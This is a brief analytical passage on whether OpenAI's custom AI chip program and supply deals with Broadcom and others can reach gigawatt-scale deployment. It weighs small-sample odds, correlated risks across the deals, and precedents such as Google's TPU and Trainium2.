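Four chip programs and a few supply deals are too few to give a reliable success rate. None of the four companies deployed a gigawatt of its first chip, but none was trying to. They used their first chips for smaller jobs, when the whole industry bought far less computing. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for estimating odds from small samples, would give the next company a one-in-six chance of deploying a gigawatt, but the rule assumes that each attempt is alike.

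A single change, such as a fall in OpenAI's revenue, could also shrink several of the supply deals at once, because OpenAI is the buyer in all of them and the suppliers depend on the same AI boom, the same lenders and much of the same factory capacity. The deals have years left to run, so although they show how terms change early on, it is too soon to tell how many gigawatts will be delivered.

Other custom chips offer precedents for parts of the plan. Google's first TPU was an inference chip that succeeded in its first generation, and Trainium2 was deployed at roughly the scale of OpenAI's first phase in little more than a year. Neither is a precedent for going from a first chip to more than 6 gigawatts in two years, as Broadcom's outlook for OpenAI requires.
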